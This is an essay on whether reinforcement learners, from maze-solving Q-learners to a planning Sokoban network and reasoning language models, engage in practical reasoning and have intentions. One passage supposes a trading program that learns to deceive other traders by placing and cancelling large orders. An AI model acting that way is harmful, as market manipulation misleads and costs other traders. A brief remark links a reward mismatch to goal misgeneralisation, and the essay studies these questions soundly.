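People do many things intentionally without reasoning about them first, which suggests that an agent might have intentions even if it doesn't plan. Ashton and Franklin argued in 2025 that model-free agents can have intentions. A driver who changes gear during a conversation does so out of habit, but nobody would call it an accident. They also appealed to the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition of intention, which doesn't require planning. On his definition, someone intends a result if they act because they want it and believe the action might bring it about.

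The argument matters because the law often treats intended harm differently from accidental harm, and some wrongs, such as deception, require intent. If only planners could have intentions, a company might avoid the question of intent by using a program that learned its behaviour without a model of its environment.

The driver's habit of reaching for the gear lever still depends on a belief about what the lever does. If a passenger says that the clutch is broken, the driver will stop reaching for the lever. A habit in the psychologists' strict sense doesn't depend on such a belief, and the Q-learner's choices resemble that kind of habit. The example of the driver is therefore of limited help, because everyday intentional habits may not be the kind that model-free learning produces.

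Duff's definition fits the Q-learner if we treat the action value as the belief and the preference for high values as the want, but this gives the program only one intention, to get reward. For example, a trading program might learn to place large orders and cancel them because this tends to precede a profit. The trick works by misleading other traders about demand, but the program's table has no entry for what other traders believe. It records only that placing the order brings a high return. On Duff's definition, the program may have intended to profit, but there is no evidence that it intended to deceive, which a charge of deception would require. That charge would be easier to prove against a planner that predicted the other traders' reactions.

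If Ashton and Franklin are right, an agent can intend something without reasoning about it, so intention is a poor sign of practical reasoning.

### Evaluation as a response to reasons

A more ambitious defence of learned values holds that evaluation is itself an intelligent response to the world. Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, traces the idea to David Hume. Hume thought that people don't get from particular experiences to general beliefs by logic alone. Instead, the mind by default expects familiar patterns to hold in new cases, and success or failure then strengthens or weakens that expectation. Abstract rules can't replace this process, because if applying a rule always took another rule, the regress would never end. Railton sees reinforcement learning as one of the modern successors to Hume's theory, and considers such learning far more powerful than earlier researchers thought.

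He supports this with recordings from rats' brains. When a rat that knows a maze nears a junction, activity in its mental map briefly runs ahead down each path. If the rat picks one and then doesn't hear the click of the food tray opening, the activity can run back and down the other arm, and the rat turns round. While the rat rests, the activity traces routes in directions the rat has never travelled and even begins to construct shortcuts.

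These rats appear to respond to reasons, but most of what they do involves a mental map. Railton notes that their neural activity represents places ahead of them in the maze before they have overtrained on it. His evidence therefore supports the view that evaluation is intelligent when it draws on simulated outcomes. It gives less support to the view that evaluation is intelligent in an agent that looks up one stored value per move.

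Haas's argument in *The Evaluative Mind* (2023) applies more directly to stored values. She argues that the mind represents things as better or worse, as well as representing how they are, and uses these evaluations to select among options. The evaluations guide where people look and what they attend to, as well as what they choose. Haas also explores, but doesn't adopt, the stronger thesis that evaluation comes before perception and thought. She quotes the philosopher John Haugeland's complaint that classical computers "don't give a damn", and thinks that reinforcement learning partly explains what giving a damn involves.

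A map of the maze doesn't show which route is best. Without its table of rewards, R-Max would have no basis for choosing a route, so every planner needs evaluation as well as a model. The Q-learner has the evaluation without the map. It can represent a move as better than the others, which is one part of practical reasoning, but it can't represent what makes the move better, which is another part.

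Someone can also respond to a reason without reasoning. A person who has lived in a city for years may feel uneasy about an alley and take the long way round without knowing why. If similar alleys have often turned out to be dangerous, the unease is a sound response to danger. The Q-learner's values are similar, since going forward is worth 0.60 only because that way leads out. But the program responded to that fact over many runs of learning, and it need not respond to it again when it chooses.

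Sripada counts Railton, Haas and Peter Carruthers among the philosophers who defend the claim that people are reinforcement learners. If that is true, some reinforcement learners engage in practical reasoning, but it doesn't follow that they do so whenever they act on a value. Sripada lists several models of human faculties, including a model of deliberation that treats each step of thinking as an action with its own benefits and drawbacks. Suppose someone estimates the value of one route at 0.5 and another at 0.4, and there is a 20% chance that a closer look would raise the second estimate to 0.8. Looking is then worth 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.06 on average, so they should look if the drawback of the extra effort is smaller than that.

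On such a model, learned values determine what a person thinks about and when they stop. A person who had to deliberate about whether each step of deliberation was worth taking would never begin, so at some point they have to act on an evaluation without examining it. Choosing by learned value might then be an indispensable part of practical reasoning, though only a part, just as moving from premises to a conclusion without a further premise is part of all reasoning. In the maze program, learned values select only steps across squares, because there are no steps of thought to select.

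Sripada also points to a limit on what any reinforcement learner can reason about. An agent that gets a reward for cheese and none for grapes can't knowingly and competently choose grapes over cheese. It might pick grapes by accident or out of ignorance, but with better knowledge it would choose cheese. Giving it a higher-level reward for revising its rewards doesn't help, because someone has to specify that reward too. Sripada draws a conclusion about moral responsibility, but an agent can be a practical reasoner even if it can't reason about its ends. Hume held that reason alone can't supply anyone's ultimate ends, and Papineau's thoughts about the barber are practical reasoning even if he never asks why he wants shorter hair.

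Another contrast with human planning is the order of the steps. On Michael Bratman's influential account, someone first settles on an end, such as a holiday in Rome. Having formed that intention, they stop considering where to go and start considering flights and hotels. The searching program in the four-box maze instead compares four complete routes, each with its box, and so chooses the end and the means at the same time. At the next junction it may repeat the search from scratch, with no commitment to the box it picked before. Either Bratman describes only one way of planning, or the program plans without intentions in his sense.

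The maze program with a table is even further from Bratman's planner. Someone who spends half a day assembling a wardrobe keeps the goal in mind when they stop for lunch. The program takes 14 steps to reach the exit, but it keeps only its table from one choice to the next, so it would make the same move from each square however it had got there.

### Two players with the same moves

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah describes two programs that play noughts and crosses. One uses the rules to search through every sequence of moves and replies to the end of the game, then picks the move that gives the best result against the best replies. The other looks up its move in a table that covers every position. They make exactly the same moves, yet only the program that searches seems to be pursuing a win.

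The searching player and the player with the table make the same moves while the rules stay the same, so they would not differ in practical reasoning if it were only a matter of making the right moves. But suppose a new rule makes three in a row lose. Once one line of its rules is updated, the searching player avoids completing a line in the next game. The player with the table keeps completing lines until someone replaces the entries or it learns new ones. The two players therefore differ in what they would do, even if the rules never change and no observer sees the difference.

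The table's origin makes no difference to the choice. A programmer might have typed it in, a Q-learner might have learned it, or the searching player might have worked out every move in advance and saved the answers. Only an agent using the Q-learner's table is model-free in the usual sense. The saved answers came from reasoning, but looking one up is no more reasoning than reading the answer at the back of a mathematics book.

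The case also tests Papineau's idea that reasoning combines pieces of information for the first time. Noughts and crosses has few positions, so the searching player soon meets the same ones again and repeats the same calculation. It would be strange to count the first calculation as reasoning but not the repeat. A person who has forgotten the answer to a sum and works it out again is still reasoning. Novelty is better understood as a test of whether an agent can combine what it knows than as a requirement for every act of reasoning.

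### A policy after training stops

Freezing the program's policy after training doesn't change how it picks a move, so anyone who thinks that picking a move this way is practical reasoning should think so whether or not the program is still learning.

Whether the program is still learning matters to the view that learned values respond to reasons. Suppose someone walls off the way forward on the square with values of 0.60, 0.57, 0.57 and 0.54. With its table fixed and no random moves, the program walks into the new wall forever. If it is still learning, with γ at 0.95 and α at 0.5, each bump lowers the value of the move it has just tried by 2.5%. After 11 bumps into one wall or another, going back has the highest value, and the program turns round. It will need many more updates to settle on a detour, but it has responded to the wall. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza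 hold that responsible agents must be able to recognise and respond to reasons. The table alone can't do this, so if anything here responds to reasons, it is the table and the update rule together, over many steps.

Butlin still counts the program as an agent. He considers an alternative view, on which an agent must be able to learn what its actions achieve, so the program would stop being an agent when it stopped learning. He prefers his own view partly because it starts from a theory of action. His view also implies that a program becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does.

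A planner with a fixed model can't discover the new wall for itself either, but if someone adds the wall to its model, it can still plan a way round. So stopping the learning removes the only way the Q-learner can adjust to new facts, while the planner can still work out what follows from them.

### A copy trained by imitation

Butlin doesn't count a network trained to copy a reinforcement learner's moves as an agent. For Butlin, explaining one of the copy's moves by saying that it leads to the exit would merely be an interpretation of the data, because the move's usefulness played no part in how the copy learned.

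A copy of the maze program loses no practical reasoning when choosing a move if the original did none at that point, but it may lose the action values. If its training data contained only the chosen moves, it learned to go forward at a given place without learning how good that move is or how the others compare. If someone disables the forward move, the Q-learner can choose the move with the next-highest value, but the copy's training didn't cover which move comes second. The action values were the best candidate for a belief on the belief-desire account, and this copy need not have them.

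People also copy others without knowing why they act as they do. A new employee may follow a longtime colleague's route through a building, and the employee's reason is the belief that the colleague knows the way. The network has no such belief about the program it imitates. It produces the moves because training adjusted it to do so.

A network trained to copy a searching program's moves is harder to classify. It might reproduce the moves by recognising familiar positions, without searching. Or it might learn some form of search, if that is the easiest way to match thousands of the program's moves. Shah's two players show that researchers can't tell which has happened from the network's moves in familiar positions. They would have to change the rules or the layout, or look inside the network.

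## Reasoning that trained networks acquire through reinforcement learning

The best-studied network that learned to plan by trial and error plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The agent has to get four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 grid. It pushes a box by walking into it and can't pull one. A box in a corner stays there, so a careless early move can make a level impossible to finish.

In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues built an agent for the box-pushing game Sokoban without giving it a model of the game or a search procedure. Its network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has a memory laid out like the board. In the best-known version, each of three layers stores 32 numbers for every square. Before each move, the network runs through its layers three times, updating each square's numbers partly from those of its neighbours. The agent could solve levels with more boxes than it had trained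 on, and it solved more levels when it had to stand still for a few steps first. Both results suggested planning, but behaviour alone couldn't rule out that the agent had instead learned a large set of rules of thumb.

For *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues trained an agent of this kind for 250 million steps. They used an actor–critic method, in which the critic learns to estimate values, partly from its own later estimates, as in TD learning. The actor learns a policy, making a move more likely if it turned out better than the critic had estimated and less likely if worse. The agent received a reward of 1 for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing a level. It lost 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. The trained agent solved 97.3% of levels it had never seen.

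### Reading a plan from the network

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. This definition doesn't require a separate model of the environment, so a model-free agent could meet it.

For each square, they looked for the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each had five possible values, the four directions and "never". To read these values, they trained linear probes, which multiply the numbers stored for a square by fixed weights and add up the results. A probe with 32 inputs and five possible values has only 160 weights, so it is very unlikely to be solving the puzzle itself.

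The table gives the probes' F1 scores for box pushes. An F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a probe finds most of the relevant cases and most of the cases it flags are relevant.

| Next push off the square | Probe on the network's second layer | Probe on the board itself |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Up | 0.91 | 0 |
| Down | 0.93 | 0 |
| Left | 0.92 | 0 |
| Right | 0.92 | 0.31 |

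The comparison in the last column is weak because that probe received only the contents of a single square. When the researchers gave it the eight surrounding squares as well, its scores for the four directions rose to about 0.4, still far below the network's.

The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The plan is therefore more like a route marked on a map than a list of moves. Bush and colleagues also tested for a list of moves by training probes to predict each of the agent's next ten moves. These probes had 64 times as many weights but did only a little better than probes that used the board.

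A more powerful probe could do some of the planning itself, for example by decoding one move at a time and using the early moves to work out the later ones. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* guards against this by decoding the whole plan at once.

### How the plan forms

Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation. Over those rounds, the plan they decoded came to match the agent's later behaviour more closely.

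The network built parts of its plan forward from the boxes and other parts backward from the targets until they met. Computer scientists call this bidirectional search, and it can greatly reduce the number of sequences to consider. With three options at every step, a search from one end for a ten-step route may have to consider 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences, while two searches that meet in the middle need only 2 × 3⁵ = 486. The network also extended several routes in the same round, which standard search programs don't do.

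The network revised its plans too. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a short corridor, which would have blocked the agent's only path to another box. Within a few rounds, it switched to a longer route. In another level, it first planned to push two boxes to the same target. One box could reach only that target, and the network redirected the other box.

The researchers also added a wall partway through some levels, blocking a route the agent was planning to use, and the agent changed its plan to go around it. Learning was off, so the agent found the new route without the updates that the maze program would have needed. These examples come from levels the researchers designed to make plans easy to see, so they show what the network can do but not how often it does it.

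In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a similar agent and predicted its box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Standing still for six steps raised the agent's success rate by 4.7%, though waiting more than 16 steps slightly reduced the benefit. The agent also gave itself extra time early in a level, often by walking in a circle back to where it started, although each step reduced its reward by 0.1. Its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times.

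### Changing the plan

A probe may find a plan in a network that doesn't use it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore tests language models in two ways, checking whether a probe can read a plan and whether altering the network's activity changes what the model writes. Some models passed only the first test. Whether a model passed the second depended on its size and architecture.

Bush and colleagues ran the second kind of test on the Sokoban agent. They made 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push the last box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They then added the probe's weights for "never" to the network's memory of squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to its memory at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as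 successful only if the agent took the long route and still solved the level. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random weights.

| Layer altered | Agent took the long path | With random weights | Box took the long route | With random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes sometimes worked, perhaps because any disturbance can divert the agent from its usual path. Changes made with the probe's weights worked much more often, and the decoded plan usually changed along with the behaviour.

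The timing of the plans during training is also consistent with this. Bush and colleagues examined the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The agent began to benefit reliably from standing still only once the researchers could decode its plans well with probes.

### Whether the network searches a model

The 2024 study found that the network had a plan, but tentatively concluded that the network did not search, in the sense of generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. The researchers couldn't find a predicted value for each plan inside the network, and the levels where extra time helped the network weren't the ones where a standard search program had to consider more positions.

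A year later, some of the same researchers traced how the network builds its plans (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*). They could read a plan from certain numbers in the memory without a probe. For example, one of the 32 numbers that a layer stores for each square might be high on every square from which a box will move right. Across the three layers, 59 of the 96 numbers per square represented routes in this way. Erasing what those 59 had stored from one step to the next cut the agent's success rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%.

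The connections between neighbouring squares extend the routes. If a box is due to move right from one square, they raise the "right" number on the next square, where the push would put it. At a wall, the number becomes negative, and the negative value spreads back along the route until it disappears. When two routes for the same box are equally good, each suppresses the other until only the slightly stronger one remains. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this suppression in one such level, both routes stayed active.

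Taufeeque and colleagues describe the connections as part of a learned transition model because they encode where each push leads. The agent is model-free only in that its designers gave it no model and its training method used none.

It is less clear that the network compares plans by their value. Its reward included a penalty for every step, but its stored routes don't include their length. The network usually picks the shorter of two routes because that route is the first to connect a box to a target. The researchers exploited this to make the network take the longer route. This mismatch between the reward and what the network computes resembles goal misgeneralisation, but is harmless.

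The agent therefore meets Bush and colleagues' definition of planning, though it evaluates routes roughly, rejecting impossible ones and favouring those completed early. If, as Butlin holds, forward search through a model is enough for acting for reasons, the case that this agent acts for reasons is much stronger than the case that the maze program does.

### When competence requires a model

The Sokoban results concern one kind of network and one game, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must represent the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that an intelligent agent might not need to do this, because the world is its own best model.

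The analysis assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, in which every state can be reached from every other. It also assumes that the chance of moving from one state to another after a given action never changes, and that the agent has at least two actions. The agent receives a goal as well as a state, so it can act differently in the same state under different goals. Goals can be sequences, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", and can offer alternatives, such as "repair the machine or fetch an engineer". The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

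For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would succeed 50% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 40% of the time.

The proof extracts the model by giving the agent a series of choices. Suppose a button opens a door with an unknown probability, and the agent will press it ten times. It can aim for the door to open at most r times or more than r times, and its first move shows which it has chosen. If the true probability is 0.7, the chances are:

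| r | At most r openings | More than r openings | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most 8 |

An agent that always chooses well switches between 6 and 7. An observer who doesn't know the probability can work out from this that it lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. More presses narrow the range, and the observer can repeat the procedure for every action in every state. The general limit on the error is:

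|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

P is the true probability of a transition, and P̂ is the estimate taken from the agent's choices. If P is 0.7 and the agent is perfect, the error in P̂ is at most 0.20 when n is 11 and 0.06 when n is 101. If the agent has only half the best possible chance of success, the maximum error for n = 101 rises to 0.09. So an agent that often fails at very long tasks must still have an accurate model.

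Richens and colleagues tried a version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to these agents. The recovered models were still fairly accurate, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem doesn't apply to the maze program. We can't give the program different goals, because its table has no place for a goal. "Reach the exit" also has a depth of only 1, however many moves it takes, and at that depth the formula divides by zero and sets no limit. Richens and colleagues proved separately that nothing can be recovered from an agent whose goals all concern the next state. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. If it prefers the left lever to the right, their chances of working could be 0.9 and 0.1, or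 0.6 and 0.5.

Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem also does not show that an agent uses its model to plan. A table that listed the best action for every goal and every history would meet all the theorem's conditions. An observer could recover the model from the table's entries, but looking up an entry would involve no planning. The theorem identifies what information a capable agent must contain, but researchers have to look inside the agent to find out how it uses that information.

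### When thinking pays

When the Sokoban agent moves in circles, it earns no reward and ends up where it started, but doing so leads it to choose better moves. Hanna and Corrado study when reward alone will lead an agent to take such steps, which they call thinking.

A thought Markov decision process adds a thought state to the usual state, and thought actions to the usual actions. At each step, the agent takes either an ordinary action, which may earn a reward and change the world but leaves the thought state alone, or a thought action, which changes only the thought state. Because a thought action uses up a step, thinking delays any reward.

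Their first result is that an agent with the best possible policy never thinks. If thinking would lead the agent to turn left, it could turn left immediately and get its reward sooner. Thinking can help only an agent that hasn't yet learned the best action.

For such an agent, improving the policy selects a thought action when its value is higher than that of every ordinary action:

γv(s, τ′) > r + γv(s′, τ)

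Here s is the present state, τ is the present thought state, and τ′ is the thought state after thinking. On the right, r is the reward for an ordinary action and s′ is the state that action leads to. Hanna and Corrado prove that the agent will start to think only if v(s, τ′) is greater than v(s, τ), which means its policy must already do better in the new thought state than in the present one.

The paper illustrates this with a corridor that has a goal at the right-hand end. The agent always walks left in one thought state and always walks right in the other. Suppose it is three steps from the goal, in the thought state that makes it walk left, with γ at 0.9 and a reward of 1 for arriving. If it steps right without changing its thought state, it will then turn back, so the step is worth 0. If it changes its thought state first, it will reach the goal on the fourth step, which is worth 0.9³,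 or about 0.73, so it learns to think by changing its thought state before it moves.

Later the agent learns to stop thinking before it moves. In the square next to the goal, stepping right earns a reward of 1 immediately, so the agent soon does this without thinking. Once it does, stepping right from one square further back is worth 0.9, while thinking first is worth 0.81. The habit of going straight to the goal spreads back along the corridor, one square per round of improvement, until the agent no longer thinks in any square.

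Two of their assumptions limit how far this applies. The environment can't change while the agent thinks, which is true of a chessboard but not of traffic. Rewards also can't be negative, because an agent that expected a penalty could put it off by thinking forever.

They tested the idea on a 5×5 grid. First, they trained a network to imitate an agent that wandered between two opposite corners. Whenever that agent changed its destination, it output "A" for the lower right or "B" for the upper left. Next, they rewarded the network only for visiting the lower right and then the upper left, a sequence it had never practised as a single task.

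| Network | Result of training by reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation first, letters allowed | Learned fastest |
| Imitation first, letters blocked | Learned, but much more slowly |
| No imitation, letters allowed or blocked | Did not learn |

The successful network output "A", moved to the first corner, output "B", and moved to the second. Even with the letters blocked, a few moves in one direction could trigger the rest of a familiar trip, which explains why the second network learned at all.

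This shows that reward can teach an agent to take steps that help only by changing what it does next, but not that those steps are reasoning. The letters trigger two learned skills, and neither letter is a conclusion drawn from anything. By this definition, a golfer who putts better because he silently repeats a lucky word would also be thinking.

### How reasoning models are trained

Language models come closer to reasoning in the ordinary sense, because their intermediate steps have content. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. They then give it problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums or coding tasks, and reward correct answers.

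In reinforcement learning terms, each piece of text the model writes is an action. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which the state is the question plus everything the model has written so far. It proposes keeping the state at a constant size instead, because long reasoning requires a lot of computation when the state keeps growing. Unlike the maze program, the model can settle on an intermediate step and use it later in both arrangements.

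DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, writes its reasoning between two markers. During training, a program checked only the final answer, and the model also earned a small reward for using the markers properly.

Many of these methods use a policy gradient instead of TD learning:

θ ← θ + α(G − b)∇log π

The symbol θ stands for the network's weights and G for the reward the answer earned. The baseline b is a typical reward, and ∇log π is the change in the weights that would make this answer more likely. DeepSeek's version samples several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. If two answers out of four are correct, the baseline is 0.5, so the correct answers become more likely and the others less likely. The same result applies to every part of an answer, including the reasoning. This method doesn't estimate future reward, though some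 others train a critic to do so.

Suppose a model writes out its working in one answer out of ten, and is correct 90% of the time when it does and 10% of the time when it doesn't. Its average reward is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Answers with working average 0.72 above that, and answers without it average 0.08 below. Training therefore favours writing out the working, although the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct.

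Hanna and Corrado looked for such a gap in 11 openly available models that they had not trained further. They asked each model to add five four-digit numbers, either directly or after some lines of working. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 7.2% without the working and from 28.5% to 96.1% with it.

The experiment is weaker evidence than it appears from the figures, because the researchers wrote the working themselves. They included the correct partial sums, which left the model with only one addition to do. The experiment shows that these models can use a good line of thought, as the theory requires, but to learn from reward, a model must also produce one fairly often by itself. According to Hanna and Corrado's theory, thinking makes rewards easier to find if the chance of having the right thought, multiplied by the chance of success after it, exceeds the chance of success without it.

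### Whether training creates reasoning or draws it out

If reward can only strengthen thoughts that a model already has some chance of producing, then most of its reasoning ability may come from pretraining. To test this, Yang Yue and colleagues let models try each problem many times. They reported in 2025 that models trained with reward did better than their pretrained versions on a single attempt, but that the pretrained versions solved more problems when both had many attempts. This suggests that training with reward made good answers more frequent without adding new ones, and even lost a few.

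A pretrained model can do worse than a model trained with reinforcement learning on a single attempt, yet solve more problems when both get many attempts. Suppose the pretrained model solves each problem on 5% of its attempts. It then has a 99.4% chance of solving a given problem at least once in 100 attempts. If the trained model always solves nine problems out of ten and never solves the tenth, it will solve 90% of the problems however many attempts it gets.

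Mingjie Liu and colleagues found opposing evidence the same year. They trained a model with reinforcement learning for much longer and on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the pretrained version could not, no matter how many attempts it had.

Whether a pretrained model solves a problem at least once in many attempts is an imperfect measure of its ability. With enough attempts, a program that wrote random letters would eventually produce any proof without reasoning. A model that finds a solution once in 100 attempts also usually can't tell which attempt was right. Training that makes a rare success reliable therefore improves the model's ability, even if the model could already produce every step.

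The grid experiment suggests that the two sides may be describing different parts of the same process. The network learned two skills by imitation, and without them it learned nothing from reward. But the agent it imitated had never deliberately used the skills in sequence. The network learned to do that through reinforcement learning. Nobody knows how far this carries over to a large language model, which has vastly more skills to combine.

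### Whether the architecture deserves the credit

The Sokoban agent had no pretraining, so a sceptic has to credit its reasoning to the design of its network instead. The design does suit the game, because a push affects only neighbouring squares and the network passes information between neighbouring squares. Its repeated rounds of computation are also well suited to extending a route step by step.

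But the design alone doesn't produce plans, since probes found none until the network had trained for some time. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different design, a 24-block network that keeps no memory between moves and runs through its blocks only once. Its plans for the boxes became clearer over roughly the first ten blocks, and its plans for its own movements over the first 16. Altering its plans changed its behaviour too.

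*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compares agents that carry memory from one move to the next with agents that don't, using Sokoban, a game that rewards planning. Given about the same amount of computation, the agents with memory did better at every compute budget. At the smallest budget, the best agent with memory had four layers, while the best agent without memory had eight.

There is less evidence outside Sokoban. Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of agent on a small version of Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. Their original probes found little. Other probes could predict which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps, but the researchers call these results very preliminary. It remains unclear whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

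### What this implies for the update rule

Unlike the maze program's table, the Sokoban network could compute between receiving a state and choosing a move. Training taught it to search at that stage because searching solved more levels.

Agents also do not need TD learning to acquire reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's training method uses no value estimates, and the network in the grid experiment used a policy gradient to learn when to think. *Where's the Plan?* notes that networks that learn only to predict the next step can also develop representations of plans. Several quite different learning rules can apparently produce a network that plans, provided that planning helps with whatever the rule strengthens.

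The learning rule still helps explain why the reasoning is there. The Sokoban agent walks in circles because agents that did so finished more levels, and a language model writes out its working because answers with working earned more reward. In much the same way, natural selection explains why people can reason, even though it doesn't reason itself.

These networks can also drop a conclusion when the reason for it no longer holds, which the TD program could do only by further learning. The Sokoban network abandons a route when a wall removes the reason for taking it. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes detects a mistake in its working and starts again, which Bush and colleagues compare to the Sokoban agent's revisions. Both networks make these corrections while running, without changing their weights.
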